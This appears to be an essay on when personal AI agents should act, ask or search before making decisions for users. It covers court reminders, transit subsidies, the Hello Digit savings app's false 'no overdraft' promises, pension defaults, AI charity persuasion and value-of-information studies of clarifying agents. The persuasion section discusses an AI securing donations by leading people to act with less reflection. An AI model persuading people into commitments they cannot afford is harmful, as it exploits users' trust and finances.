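If the cost of transport keeps people away from court, free transport should bring them in. Brough, Freedman and colleagues (2022), in *Can transportation subsidies reduce failures to appear in criminal court?*, tested this in Seattle with 468 defendants leaving jail. On randomly chosen days, defendants received a transit card. The first cards held $15. Half of the recipients used this up within 22 days, but the first hearing came an average of 27 days after they got the card. Later cards gave two to three months of free travel.

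Even the longer pass made no visible difference. Among defendants released while it was on offer, 49 percent missed a pretrial hearing, both with the pass and without it. Across both kinds of card, defendants in the treatment group were somewhat more likely to have a warrant issued during their case. The pandemic cut the trial short, so the estimates are imprecise, and the longer pass could have reduced missed hearings by as much as 15 percentage points. Even with a reduction that large, preventing one missed hearing would have cost at least $500.

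Sixty-three percent of the defendants used their passes within 60 days, and those who did averaged about 1.3 boardings a day. So they valued free travel, but the fare was apparently not what kept most of the absent ones from court. As Brough and colleagues point out, nobody in the trial had asked for help with transport. The designers had guessed that the fare was the barrier, much as the designer of a reminder guesses that people forget.

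A far larger vaccination trial had a similar result. Milkman, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not*, studied more than three million customers of the American pharmacy chain CVS. Text reminders raised the share who got a COVID-19 booster within 30 days by 1.05 percentage points, or 21 percent. Adding the offer of a free return trip with Lyft, a taxi app, had no further benefit, although both experts and members of the public had expected it to help a lot. However, the people in the trial had been vaccinated before, so the sample included almost no one who had never been able to reach a vaccination site.

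Trials of cheaper everyday transport have also had modest results. In *Eliminating Fares to Expand Opportunities*, Brough, Freedman and Phillips (2024) found that free public transport had no significant effect on the paid hours or earnings of people on low incomes, though they saw signs of better financial and physical health. In a trial of discounted fares around Pittsburgh, Chizeck and Mbonu found minimal effects on health care use, receipt of social services and well-being.

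These results suggest that an assistant should not assume a practical barrier whenever someone fails to act. They are weaker evidence about people whose barrier was transport, because each trial averages the effect over everyone who received the offer. If 3 percent of a group need a ride and nothing else, free rides can raise attendance by at most 3 percentage points, and a trial of 468 people would almost certainly fail to detect an increase that small.

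A service can also let people say what is stopping them. According to Safety and Justice Challenge's *Removing Barriers to Pretrial Appearance* (2021), the public defender in Tulsa County, Oklahoma, introduced two-way text reminders that connect clients with a case manager, who can help with needs such as transport. This should mean fewer rides go to people who don't need them. But Owens and Sloan's later abstract suggests that working with local social services may not reduce missed court dates much, and calls for more research.

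### Hello Digit

Automated saving makes the decision for the user, unlike a court reminder, which leaves it to the recipient. A wrong guess about what the user can afford therefore costs them money before they have done anything.

Hello Digit, a San Francisco company, launched a savings app in February 2015. Customers had to give it access to their checking account. The app used an algorithm to analyze the account data, set the timing and amount of each transfer, and move the money automatically. These transfers, called auto-saves, went into an account that the company held in its own name for its customers' benefit. The money counted towards goals the customer had set, such as a holiday, or by default towards a "Rainy Day Fund". The company later charged customers $5 a month.

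The company told customers that the tool "never transfers more than you can afford" and offered a "no overdraft guarantee". It said overdrafts were unlikely and promised to pay the fee if an auto-save caused one. On 10 August 2022 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued an order against the company, finding that the transfers had routinely caused overdrafts and that customers had complained about them every day.

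The company estimated that the service caused overdrafts for around 1 to 2 percent of its users, according to Vixio's *Hello Digit, Goodbye Savings* (2022). But the company had promised every customer that this would not happen, and it had received nearly 70,000 refund requests since 2017.

The company refused many refund requests. Until at least mid-2020, it refunded no more than two overdrafts per customer. According to NAFCU's *Algorithmic Action* (2022), written for American credit unions, it also turned down people who had disconnected their bank account or cancelled their subscription because of an overdraft.

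Both rules worked against customers on tight budgets. People with irregular pay or bills are more likely than others to be overdrawn a third time, and from the third overdraft on, the company paid nothing for the mistake. Disconnecting the account was the most sensible precaution because it was the surest way to stop the transfers, but customers who did so lost the refund.

The company also had a reason to hold more of its customers' money. When it introduced the monthly fee in 2017, it told customers it would stop keeping the interest on their savings, but the CFPB found that it still kept a significant amount of it.

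The order required the company to pay a $2.7 million penalty, stop misrepresenting the tool and pay the refunds it had wrongly refused. CFPB's *Hello Digit, LLC*, the regulator's page on the case, puts those refunds at $68,145 or more. That is less than a dollar per request received, so probably either the company had already paid many of the requests or many did not qualify. The regulator has since ended or weakened more than twenty of its other orders, but Hello Digit's is not on the July 2026 list in Protect Borrowers, Consumer Federation of America and Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund's *CFPB Enforcement Actions Dismissed or Terminated Under Trump’s CFPB* (2026).

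### What the algorithm probably missed

The CFPB found that the company had deceived customers about overdrafts, refunds and interest. It did not find that a savings algorithm breaks the law whenever it misjudges what a customer can spare. If the company had advertised the same transfers honestly, customers would have paid the same bank fees, but the CFPB would have had no false promise to penalize.

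The order is less specific about the technical details. According to the summary in Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB enters into consent order with fintech company* (2022), the company knew from the start that limitations in its algorithms kept it from precisely predicting a suitable amount. We can only infer what those limitations were.

The most likely cause of the overdrafts is that account data show future expenses only if they resemble past ones. Money Peach's *Automatically Save Money Without Feeling It*, a review of the app, lists its inputs as the current balance, recent spending, upcoming automatic bills and expected income. The app estimated the last two from the account's history. An annual registration fee or a car repair not yet billed would hardly show up in any of these. Late wages or a purchase made during a transfer could also have caused overdrafts.

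Customers could protect themselves by setting a minimum balance, and the app would not take their account below it. Money Peach reports a suggested minimum of $200. With that setting, the app could move at most $5.43 that day from an account holding $205.43. According to Credit.com's *Digit App Review*, the app could also move money back from savings when the balance fell too low.

Like the slider on the Ontario thermostats, a minimum balance lets people set a limit without giving a reason. But they have to know what limit they need. The nurse has $900 in his account and $600 of bills due tomorrow. With a minimum of $200, the app could take up to $700 and leave him $400 short. A minimum of $600 would protect him, but he has forgotten the bills, so he has no reason to set one that high. In the credit union experiment, people predicted their spending better after giving reasons why the coming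 week might be unusual. A savings app could ask its customers for such reasons too.

### Automatic pensions and later debt

Employers who enrol staff in a pension by default also save on their behalf. Unlike Hello Digit, they usually take a fixed share of each pay packet before it reaches the employee's bank account, so staff can see what is left and plan around it. An employee who cannot spare the money may still borrow to replace it, and the pension provider would record the saving but not the debt.

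Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Borrowing to Save?*, tested whether automatic enrolment in a savings plan led people to borrow more. They studied civilian employees of the US Army, which began to enrol new staff automatically in 2010, and compared people hired before and after the change. Four years after hiring, automatic enrolment had raised total contributions by 4.1 percent of a year's salary. They found no significant change in credit scores or in debt excluding car loans and first mortgages, and little sign of financial distress.

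Automatic enrolment in British pensions increased borrowing as well as saving. Beshears, Blakstad and colleagues (2024), in *Does Pension Automatic Enrollment Increase Debt?*, used its staggered introduction at about 160,000 small employers to estimate the effects. Each month of enrolment added £32 to £38 to the average employee's pension savings, but also £7 to unsecured debt such as personal loans and overdrafts, offsetting about a fifth of the extra saving. Employees also took on more mortgage debt, partly because more of them had mortgages.

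On average, this does not look like hardship, because loan defaults fell and credit scores rose slightly. Somebody who borrows a little more while building up a pension may well be better off. But £7 a month is an average, like the discomfort figure for the Ontario homes, and could include much larger amounts for a few people. Expensive overdraft debt can easily grow faster than a pension, and pension money is locked away for decades. People who cannot afford this may opt out, but, as with default electricity prices, staying in is weak evidence that the arrangement suits someone.

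### Persuading people to give or buy

A conversational agent can try to persuade people as well as set defaults. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 18 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity Save the Children. Participants in an online study chatted by text with the AI, with a canvasser, or with an AI that discussed a neutral topic. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

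Compared with the neutral conversation, the canvassers raised average donations by 6.6 pence and the AI, Claude Opus 4.6, raised them by 21.3 pence. More people donated after talking to the AI, and those who did gave larger amounts. Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to. Judging by these ratings, it did not raise more money by wearing people down.

The money was real, but it came from a bonus that nobody had budgeted for, and the most anyone could lose was £1. This made the experiment safe for participants, but the result cannot show what happens when people need the money for rent. Hackenburg and colleagues note that larger or recurring donations may respond differently. Their analysis of donations adjusts for age, ideology, and people's earlier support for the charity and willingness to give, but not for income or what they could afford.

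Suppose an agent persuades two people to give £20 a month. One gives up a streaming service. The other already has an overdraft and pays a £10 fee in months when the gift goes out before her wages come in. The charity's records show two equal successes. Uptake measures whether the agent changed what people did, but benefit depends on what they gave up to do it, and the charity has no data on that. (The children who receive help benefit either way, which is a good reason to ask for donations and a bad reason to assume that every donor can spare one.)

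After effective persuasion, uptake is an especially poor guide to whether people can afford what they agreed to. An ordinary purchase is some evidence that the buyer thought it affordable, but a skilled persuader can lead people to act on less reflection than usual, which makes the purchase weaker evidence. In their experiments on political attitudes, Hackenburg and colleagues found that participants were largely unable to tell a persuader's accurate claims from inaccurate ones. They also cite research showing that AI can persuade people to make purchases. In those cases, the seller has no charitable purpose to weigh against the buyer's loss.

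A better measure would be later behaviour, such as the cancellations, refund requests and missed payments a charity or shop sees in the following months. Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later and could no longer detect an effect from either the AI or the canvassers. That shows the persuasion had faded, but not that anyone regretted the first gift.

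### Whether nudges distract from removing barriers

*The i-frame and the s-frame* (Chater and Loewenstein, 2022) makes the best-known case against relying on nudges. Chater and Loewenstein are behavioural scientists who were once enthusiastic about them. They use "i-frame" for policies that try to correct individual behaviour and "s-frame" for policies that change the system of rules, prices and institutions in which people act. They argue that focusing on individuals has produced mostly small effects and has drawn attention and political support away from larger reforms. Companies that would lose from reform have encouraged this focus. The oil company BP, for example, promoted the idea of a personal carbon footprint.

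Some experimental evidence supports the claim about political attention. In six experiments, Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019), in *Nudging out support for a carbon tax*, found that people were less likely to back a carbon tax when a green-energy default was also on offer. The effect disappeared when the researchers told people how little the default would achieve and made the tax seem less costly. So the default reduced support mainly by raising false hopes, which honest reporting can correct.

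In commentaries published with Chater and Loewenstein's article, other researchers replied that the two approaches often complement each other and that governments can pursue both. A cheap text message does not have to delay a new bus route. Reforms can take years, and someone with a hearing on Thursday needs help before then.

The court trials partly support both sides. The reminders worked at very low cost, while free travel did not measurably help, though it seems the more serious remedy. But a transit card is a small subsidy to an individual and leaves the court's rules unchanged. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues suggest changing the rules as well, for instance by letting people settle minor cases online or by reserving warrants for the worst cases. With the online option, a defendant with no babysitter could deal with a minor case from home, even if no one knew about the child.

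Nudging has also helped the case for reform by countering the belief that people miss court deliberately. Fishbane and colleagues found that the public sees missed court dates as more deliberate than criminal justice professionals do, and that this view lowers support for making court information clearer. Trials in which a text message prevents a fifth of warrants are good evidence against that belief. ideas42's *Identifying and Addressing the Real Barriers to Appearing in Court* goes further and attributes most missed dates to a lack of resources and to fear of the courts. The reminder trials do not establish this, because they show only that many people come when reminded, not why the others stay away.

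Successful reminders also carry a risk for people who cannot come to court. By the formula above, these people make up a larger share of those still absent after the reminders, because the reminders have removed many of the people who forgot. But once a court has sent three texts, officials may become too ready to believe that anyone still absent has chosen not to come.

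## When an agent should ask, search or act

If a defendant is still absent after three texts, the court can telephone and ask why. That is practical for one hearing, but a personal agent makes many small decisions a day, and a user who had to answer a question about each one would gain little from using it.

For each decision, the agent can act on its best guess, leave things as they are, look for the answer in records it already has, or ask. Decision theory compares these options by expected value, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is.

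### A rule for the nurse's thermostat

Suppose the agent is deciding whether to let the nurse's house warm up this afternoon. If he has no constraint against it, he saves about $2 ($40 a month over 20 working days). If he does, he loses a day's sleep, which he would pay $30 to avoid. The agent has no information about his shifts but estimates a 10 percent chance of such a constraint. The attention he needs to read and answer a question is worth 50 cents to him.

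Let p be the probability of a constraint, g the gain if there is none, h the harm if there is one, and c the cost of a question. The options are then worth:

- Act now: (1 − p)g − ph = 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 30 = −$1.20
- Leave things alone: $0
- Ask, and act only if there is no constraint: (1 − p)g − c = 0.9 × 2 − 0.5 = $1.30

So the agent should ask. Asking is better than acting when the burden of asking, c, is less than the harm it can be expected to prevent, ph. It is better than leaving things alone when c is less than the gain it can be expected to make possible, (1 − p)g. With the nurse's figures, both conditions hold when p is between 1.7 and 75 percent. Below that range the agent should act without asking him, and above it the agent should leave the thermostat alone, also without asking.

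A free answer would raise the agent's expected payoff from $0 to $1.80, so the value of information here is $1.80. If the answer stays true for all 20 working days of the month, it is worth $36, while the question still costs 50 cents. Lasting constraints such as night work are therefore the best ones to ask about.

Searching can be cheaper than asking. Say a look through the nurse's email costs 10 cents and has a 40 percent chance of turning up a roster that settles the matter either way. If it fails, the agent can still ask. This plan is worth 1.80 − 0.10 − 0.6 × 0.50 = $1.40, slightly more than asking at once. Searching first pays whenever the search costs less than its chance of success multiplied by the cost of the question. (The 10 cents should include whatever the nurse minds about an agent reading his email.)

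If an agent serves only the utility's load target, h is 0, so c < ph never holds and the agent has no reason to ask.

### When the answer is false or nobody corrects the mistake

The $1.30 figure is correct only if the nurse tells the truth about his constraint, and the −$1.20 figure only if nobody can repair a mistake. The best option changes if either assumption fails.

| Situation | Act now | Leave alone | Ask | Best option |
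|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answers, no corrections | −$1.20 | $0 | $1.30 | Ask |
| The user always notices and undoes 90% of the harm | $1.50 | $0 | $1.30 | Act |
| The user can undo 90% but notices only half the time | $0.15 | $0 | $1.30 | Ask |
| No corrections, and half of constrained users say there is no problem | −$1.20 | $0 | −$0.20 | Leave alone |

When the user can undo 90 percent of the harm, a mistake costs $3 instead of $30, and acting is worth 0.9 × $2 − 0.1 × $3 = $1.50. Acting is then better than asking, because the user has to correct the agent only one time in ten but would have to answer a question every time. Even if each correction costs another 50 cents, acting is still worth $1.45.

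This is a good argument for agents that act first and make their actions easy to undo, but only if the user notices nearly every mistake. With these figures, acting first is no longer the better choice once the user misses more than about 7 percent of the mistakes. The sleeping nurse notices only when the heat wakes him, and by then he has lost some sleep.

False answers are just as damaging. If half of the constrained users say that nothing stands in the way, the agent goes ahead and harms 5 percent of all users, so asking is worth 1.80 − 0.05 × 30 − 0.50 = −$0.20. Once more than 43 percent of constrained users answer this way, leaving the thermostat alone is better than asking. A rate that high is plausible, since many patients in the survey by Levy and colleagues had kept something relevant from a clinician, and people easily forget their own irregular bills.

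### A calendar assistant from 1999

Decision theorists worked out the value of information in the 1960s. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied the same reasoning to software that offers help before the user requests it. Its example was LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's Outlook that read each email as the user opened it and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Based on that estimate, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar with an appointment filled in.

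Horvitz gave each of LookOut's options (doing nothing, asking and acting) one value for when the user wanted the service and another for when they didn't. An unwanted question is less annoying than an unwanted calendar window, but asking before a wanted action wastes a little time. The expected value of each option is a straight line when plotted against the probability that the user wants the service, and the lines cross at two thresholds. LookOut did nothing below the lower threshold, asked between the two, and acted above the upper one. Users could set the thresholds themselves.

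The nurse's thresholds of 1.7 and 75 percent are of the same kind, but they apply to the probability that a constraint exists rather than the probability that the user wants something. The stakes also differ, since a wrong guess by LookOut only meant that the user had to close a window.

### Information that would change nothing

An agent could instead ask the question that would reduce its uncertainty most. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a constraint with a 10 percent chance of applying has about 0.47 bits.

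Suppose the agent also thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the nurse will be home on Saturday evening. Asking about Saturday would remove one bit of uncertainty, twice as much as asking about his constraints. But electricity is cheap on Saturday evening and the agent would run the cooling either way, so that answer is worth nothing, while the answer about his constraints is worth $1.80.

Information has value only if it could change what the agent does. If getting it takes no resources, it also cannot make a rational agent worse off on average, since the agent can ignore it. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) attributes this theorem to the statistician I. J. Good and lists its conditions. One is that the agent's choice doesn't change how likely the possible states are, which can fail when the other party acts strategically. For example, if a utility company asked customers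 about their constraints and dropped those who admitted to one, people would learn to hide them, and their answers would become less informative.

### Assistance games

One line of work on when to ask, search or act builds on assistance games. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines an assistance game as one in which a human and a robot receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter θ that only the human can observe, though both players know the prior probability of each value of θ. Because they share the reward, the robot benefits from learning about θ and the human benefits from teaching it.

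θ normally stands for the human's goal, but it can also carry a constraint, written as a penalty, provided that some value of θ includes it. Early assistance games had about ten possible values of θ or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (2025) raised the number to about 10⁴⁰⁰ in its test environment, which is far closer to the variety of real people's goals. The prior is still an assumption, however. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), for example, follows the earlier literature in treating it as known to both players.

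### How REVOIR decides whether to ask

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, turned the assistance game into a method for language-model agents, which they call REVOIR. It needs no training. At each turn it works as follows:

1. A language model proposes several hypotheses about what the user intends and scores how well each one fits the conversation. The scores, scaled to add up to 1, are the agent's belief.
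2. The model proposes some questions. For each question and each hypothesis, it simulates the user's answer, updates the belief as if that answer had arrived, and estimates how well the agent's next action would then serve the user. The average, minus the user's effort in reading and replying, is the value of asking.
3. The model scores the action it would take now against each hypothesis. If the user could correct a mistake, it adds what the agent would gain from the correction, minus the effort of making it. The total is the value of acting.
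4. The agent asks if the value of asking is higher, and otherwise acts.

The method looks only one question ahead, so it can miss two questions that are useful only together.

In one test, agents prepared meals in a simulated household for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. REVOIR satisfied 58.8 percent of the preferences of users whose profiles it had been given as examples, and 56.0 percent for new users. A model that other researchers had fine-tuned for the task satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions. Part of REVOIR's lead came from the example profiles. Without them, it satisfied 51.5 percent for the first group and 49.5 percent for new users, about the same as an agent that always asked, but it asked one eleventh as many questions.

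Those are large savings in the user's time, though more than 40 percent of the preferences still went unmet. The score also counts every preference equally. Someone may request non-dairy milk because they like the taste or because ordinary milk makes them ill, and missing the request lowers the agent's score by the same amount in both cases.

A second test, which used ambiguous questions such as who played Santa in a film that has several versions, shows how the option of correcting a mistake changes the decision. With a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and the largest word allowance, REVOIR asked 5.57 questions on average when its answer was final. When the simulated user could reject the answer and explain why, it asked 2.58 questions and received 1.27 corrections, and its answers were about equally good. The same reasoning made acting worth $1.50 in the nurse's case, but a user can notice a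 wrong answer on a screen much more easily than a wrong thermostat setting while asleep.

The same test compared REVOIR with a version that only tried to reduce its uncertainty. When answers were final, that version asked 9.06 questions with the same allowance, and its answers scored 0.536 out of 1, against 0.553 for REVOIR. This difference is small, so the main benefit of calculating the value of information here was fewer questions for the user.

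Ordinary reasoning models did not make this trade-off well. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let GPT-5.4-mini choose freely between asking and answering at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the low setting, it asked very few questions. They found similar trends in other reasoning models and concluded that the models use the extra effort to compose a better answer rather than to consider whether to ask. This is the wrong use of effort when a constraint is unseen, because an agent cannot work out when the nurse sleeps by thinking more about the electricity tariff.

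All the users in these tests were simulated. In one variation, they brushed off a fifth of the questions with replies such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR's results held up, even as brush-offs became more frequent. But an agent can recognize a brush-off and discount it, whereas it has no such warning when a user forgets about next week's change of shift and sincerely replies that afternoons are fine.

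### The same rule in four other tasks

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents guessed an animal from a set of 100, diagnosed one of 15 diseases, recommended a flight to someone whose earlier choices they had seen, and shopped online from requests with details removed. The method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

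The main alternative to the value-of-information method was a confidence threshold, where the agent keeps asking until it is, say, 90 percent sure. Designers have to tune the threshold for every task, because how sure an agent should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In one example, a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as correctly identifying an animal. With a 90 percent threshold, the agent would have stopped after nine medical questions with the wrong diagnosis. It would have kept asking about the animal until question 17, though it had the right answer by question 8. The value-of-information agent asked more medical questions and fewer about the animal.

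The gains varied by task. With GPT-4.1 and a small penalty per question, the method scored 0.35 on the flight task after an average of 1.49 questions, while asking a fixed three or four questions scored 0.32. In online shopping, the method only tied with the best threshold.

The method did worse when the penalty for each question was higher. In the guessing and diagnosis tasks with Gemini, it led by 1.36 points with a penalty of 0.05 per question, but fell 0.90 behind the best alternative at 0.10. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, while asking nothing would have scored 0, so its questions lost more points than their answers gained. A likely reason is that the method relies on the model's own probabilities, which Dong and colleagues found less reliable for diseases than for animals. An agent that overestimates how much an answer will help asks too many questions, and this matters most for users who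 have little attention to spare.

### Several agents and one busy person

The nurse may have separate agents for his house, calendar and money, all with questions waiting when he wakes at five. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that serve the same person.

In the model, each agent lacks one piece of information but may have work that doesn't depend on it. At the start of each period the agent can submit a question, and during the period it can either search its records or do one unit of work. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. The model includes penalties for delays, searches, interruptions and answers.

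Each failed search makes the next one less promising, since it suggests that the records don't hold the answer. Let r be the probability that they do, and α the chance that a single search finds it if so. After k failures, the chance that the next search succeeds is

q(k) = rα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − r + r(1 − α)ᵏ).

If r is 60 percent and α is 50 percent, the first search has a 30 percent chance of success. The chance falls to 21 percent after one failure, then to 14, 8, 4 and 2 percent with each further failure. While the person is unavailable, an agent that has already asked should keep searching as long as q(k) multiplied by what a success would save exceeds the cost of a search. A success saves the person the effort of answering and the agent the rest of the wait. In one of the paper's examples with these probabilities, a search costs 0.1 and a success saves 3, so the agent should give up after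 five failures.

Wang and colleagues prove that having other work to do can be a reason for an agent to ask sooner. An idle agent loses time while it waits for a reply, so it may do better to search first. A busy agent loses no time by waiting because it can keep working, whereas a search would take time away from that work. In one example where the records hold the answer half the time, the idle agent should search first and the busy one should ask at once. With the busy agent, the person has a 75 percent chance of having to answer, up from 50 percent, but asking at once is still the best plan overall. The number of questions an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it uses someone's attention.

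The agents also cannot rank their questions separately, because a third task can change the order of the other two. Suppose task A is urgent but its answer is probably in the records, while task B is less urgent and its answer probably isn't. With only these two, the person should answer A first. If a third task arrives that only the person can resolve, the person should answer B first, because A's agent will probably find its answer in the records and leave the person free for the new task.

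Finding the best plan takes too much computation when there are many tasks, so Wang and colleagues estimate how much each pair of tasks would delay each other and add up the results. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, this policy's cost averaged 0.07 percent above that of the best plan. Its cost was 18.2 percent lower than always asking the most urgent question, 28.7 percent lower than searching once before asking, and 30.6 percent lower than asking in random order.

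The model generously assumes that the agents know all the probabilities, that every answer is correct, and that no agent ever acts on a guess. Wrong probability estimates did little damage on average, but in the worst case they raised the cost to about 10 percent above the optimum. For unseen constraints, the largest assumption is that each agent knows from the start that something is missing, which the nurse's thermostat agent may not suspect.

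### When in a task to ask

How much a question disrupts the user also depends on when the agent asks it. Horvitz found that LookOut's users wanted the program to wait longer before offering help when an email was longer, and the program could learn how long to wait. Calling the nurse at two in the afternoon to ask whether he sleeps during the day would disturb the sleep the question was meant to protect. An agent that is unsure about his hours should send him a message well before the first hot afternoon, so that he can read it when he is awake.

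Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how quickly the answer to an agent's question loses value during a task. They removed a piece of information from each of 84 tasks and gave it to the agent after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the steps the task would normally take. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Missing information | Known from the start | Given at 10% | Given at 50% | Given at 90% | Never given |
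|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, in short tool-use tasks | 80% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 40% |
| Constraint, in code repair | 81% | 81% | 74% | 68% | 56% |

In the tool-use tasks, information about the goal was nearly useless after the early steps, while in code repair a constraint was still worth knowing near the end. The code-repair results contradict the paper's abstract, which states that any clarification past the midpoint is worse than none. The contrast in the table may be due as much to the type of task as to the type of information, because in code repair even information about the goal was still useful 90 percent of the way through. The other two sets of tasks provide no evidence about constraints, since agents did no better on them when they knew the constraint from the start.

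Gulati and colleagues attribute the decline to commitment, meaning that the agent cannot undo steps it has already taken. If C(t) is the share of the agent's steps up to time t that depended on the missing information, the answer can be worth at most 1 − C(t) of its original value. A programmer can usually rewrite code, but the nurse cannot get back a lost day's sleep, so the agent needs the answer before it acts.

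Agents that could choose whether and when to ask tended to ask late. Each model attempted 100 office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 of them, and its first question came 43 percent of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23, starting 50 percent of the way through on average, and Gemini 3 Flash asked in none.

### Constraints the agent has not imagined

The nurse's agent asked because it had put the chance of a constraint at 10 percent. If it had never considered that someone might sleep in the afternoon, and had put the chance at 1 percent, acting would have appeared to be worth $1.68 and asking $1.48. The agent would then have let the house warm up without asking, because it had applied a sound rule to a wrong estimate.

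Economists call this unawareness. *Decision-theoretic approaches to non-knowledge in economics* (2014) reviews a proof by Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini that the standard models of information cannot represent it. In those models, a decision-maker can assign a probability, even a low one, only to states on a fixed list.

Language models reduce this problem. They are trained on a great deal of text about how people live, so a model asked why someone might need a cool bedroom in the afternoon can easily suggest that the person works nights. But the model first has to consider the question, and it then produces only a few explanations. In the question-answering test, REVOIR worked with five hypotheses at a time.

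The list also makes open questions seem less valuable than they are. REVOIR simulates answers only from its own hypotheses, so no simulated user mentions anything else. Its estimate of the value of an open question such as "Is there any reason this wouldn't work for you?" therefore leaves out the best reason to ask it, which is that the answer may reveal something the agent had not thought of. Dong and colleagues allow only yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, which leave the user no room to volunteer anything. Results from AM-Bench suggest that agents' own questions may do little to uncover constraints. Answers to them would raise completion by an estimated 15.4 percentage points when the goal was unclear, but would reduce constraint violations only to a limited extent.

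One partial remedy is to set aside some probability for the unknown. In *Unintended Consequences* (2026), an agent that knows its model may be incomplete values an action a as

ξ(a) · v* + (1 − ξ(a)) · (the value expected from the model),

where ξ(a) is the chance of meeting something the model cannot explain and v* is a guess at what that would be worth. If the thermostat agent sets ξ at 10 percent and v* at −$20, the value of acting drops from $1.68 to −$0.49. An open question that brought any hidden obstacle to light would be worth $1.28, so the agent should ask after all.

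The agent cannot calculate ξ or v* from its model, because both describe what the model leaves out. If the agent sets them too high, it will ask users too often. A provider could estimate ξ by counting how often users object for a reason that was not on the agent's list. That count would be a minimum, since it leaves out users who had such a reason but never objected.

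## How to ask people about their constraints

If the nurse's agent asked him "Do you have any constraints?", he would probably say no, because his sleeping hours seem too obvious to mention. He also doesn't know that the agent is about to let his bedroom warm up, so he can't tell which facts about his life would conflict with that plan. If his constraint were an illness or a debt, he might say no to avoid having to explain it.

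Telling agents to ask less vague questions solves only part of the problem. *SMH-Bench* (2026), a test of smart-home agents, uses a language model to judge their clarifying questions. The judge is told to fail very broad questions, such as "What do you want to do?", and questions that introduce unnecessary new assumptions or dimensions. If someone asks for a lower bill, a question about when they sleep could easily look unnecessary, even though it is the question that matters for the nurse.

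### Open questions about routines

In 2018, a project in Bristol gave 150 households internet-connected washing machines, dishwashers and dryers, to explore whether software could run them at better times for the grid. For *Towards Requirements for a Demand Side Response Energy Management System for Households*, Bird and Chitchyan (2019) interviewed 28 people, including 16 from the project, about how they used such machines, and checked the findings in two workshops.

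Households had constraints on when they could do laundry, even though a washing machine can run while people do something else. Some had little space to dry clothes. People hung washing outside in the morning in summer and near a radiator in the evening in winter, so their convenient hours changed with the season. Parents had to deal with muddy sports kit and school uniforms as they came in. Some people would not run a noisy machine at night because they feared waking the neighbours. Others wanted to be at home while a machine was running in case it malfunctioned, and two people knew of a dishwasher that had caught fire. Many also wanted to be there when the cycle ended, because wet clothes start to smell and housemates may need the machine.

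A meter shows only that this household washes at six in the evening, and few people would mention a drying rack if an app asked about their constraints on electricity use. These limits came up because the interviewers asked what people did with each machine and when. An agent can likewise ask how someone usually dries their washing.

Asking people about their constraints takes time, and the agent then has to turn a rambling answer into settings. In *Large Language Model Interface for Home Energy Management Systems*, Michelon, Zhou and Morstyn (2025) had a language model ask simulated users for eight settings, including when they left and came home and their lowest and highest comfortable temperatures. The best version recorded 97 percent of the settings correctly when the answers were precise, but only 79 percent when they were vague. It had the most trouble with the temperature limits, because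 the models sometimes converted Celsius figures unnecessarily.

Those were small models, and current ones would make fewer mistakes of this kind. But a better model can't fix the list of settings, which has only one temperature range for the whole day. A user who needs a cool room only while asleep can't enter that.

### Proposals to accept, reject or correct

An agent can show the user a plan instead of asking for limits, so that the user has something specific to react to. One person discovered that they had a limit on late meetings only when MeetMate suggested a late meeting. If the user just rejects the plan, the agent knows that it is wrong but not why, so the user also needs an easy way to say "no, but after five is fine".

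In *EnergyBridge*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a home energy agent that starts with a four-question questionnaire. Before each demand response event, the agent proposes a schedule for the cooling, the car and the appliances, and each member of the household can accept it, reject it or state a condition. The agent revises the plan to meet those conditions and stores the feedback for next time. Language models playing the households accepted 77.1 percent of its plans.

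Wu and colleagues then replayed the same plans with one component removed at a time. Acceptance fell to 65.7 percent without the memory of earlier feedback, 54.3 percent without the calendar and 45.7 percent without the questionnaire. It fell furthest, to 37.1 percent, when a generic explanation replaced the personal one. The device schedules had not changed, so the wording alone cut acceptance by more than half. A personal explanation can help people judge a plan, for instance by saying that the water will be hot by eight. But if a better explanation can double acceptance of the same schedule, acceptance is weak evidence that the schedule suits the household.

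In a check with 584 real people, participants also preferred this agent's plans, accepting 72.1 percent of them compared with 45.2 percent of a rival agent's. However, each participant was playing an assigned character, so none of them were judging the plans against their own constraints.

An agent can also write a description of the user and ask them to correct it. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) showed each of twelve people in the UK a profile that a language model had written from their survey answers. Reading it prompted them to add details such as caring duties and health conditions. One man pointed out that an agent unaware of his health problem might tell him to turn the heating down.

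After corrections and a few test questions, Fell gave the people and their agents new scenarios. One, which the interviews had not covered, involved charging electric cars more slowly when renewable power was scarce. Whenever a person and their agent took opposite sides on it, the agent was in favour and the person against. The people who objected worried about needing the car, sometimes urgently, while the agents talked about the benefits to the grid. Later in the survey, ten of the twelve people strongly agreed that their agent represented them well, but they had not seen how it answered the new scenarios.

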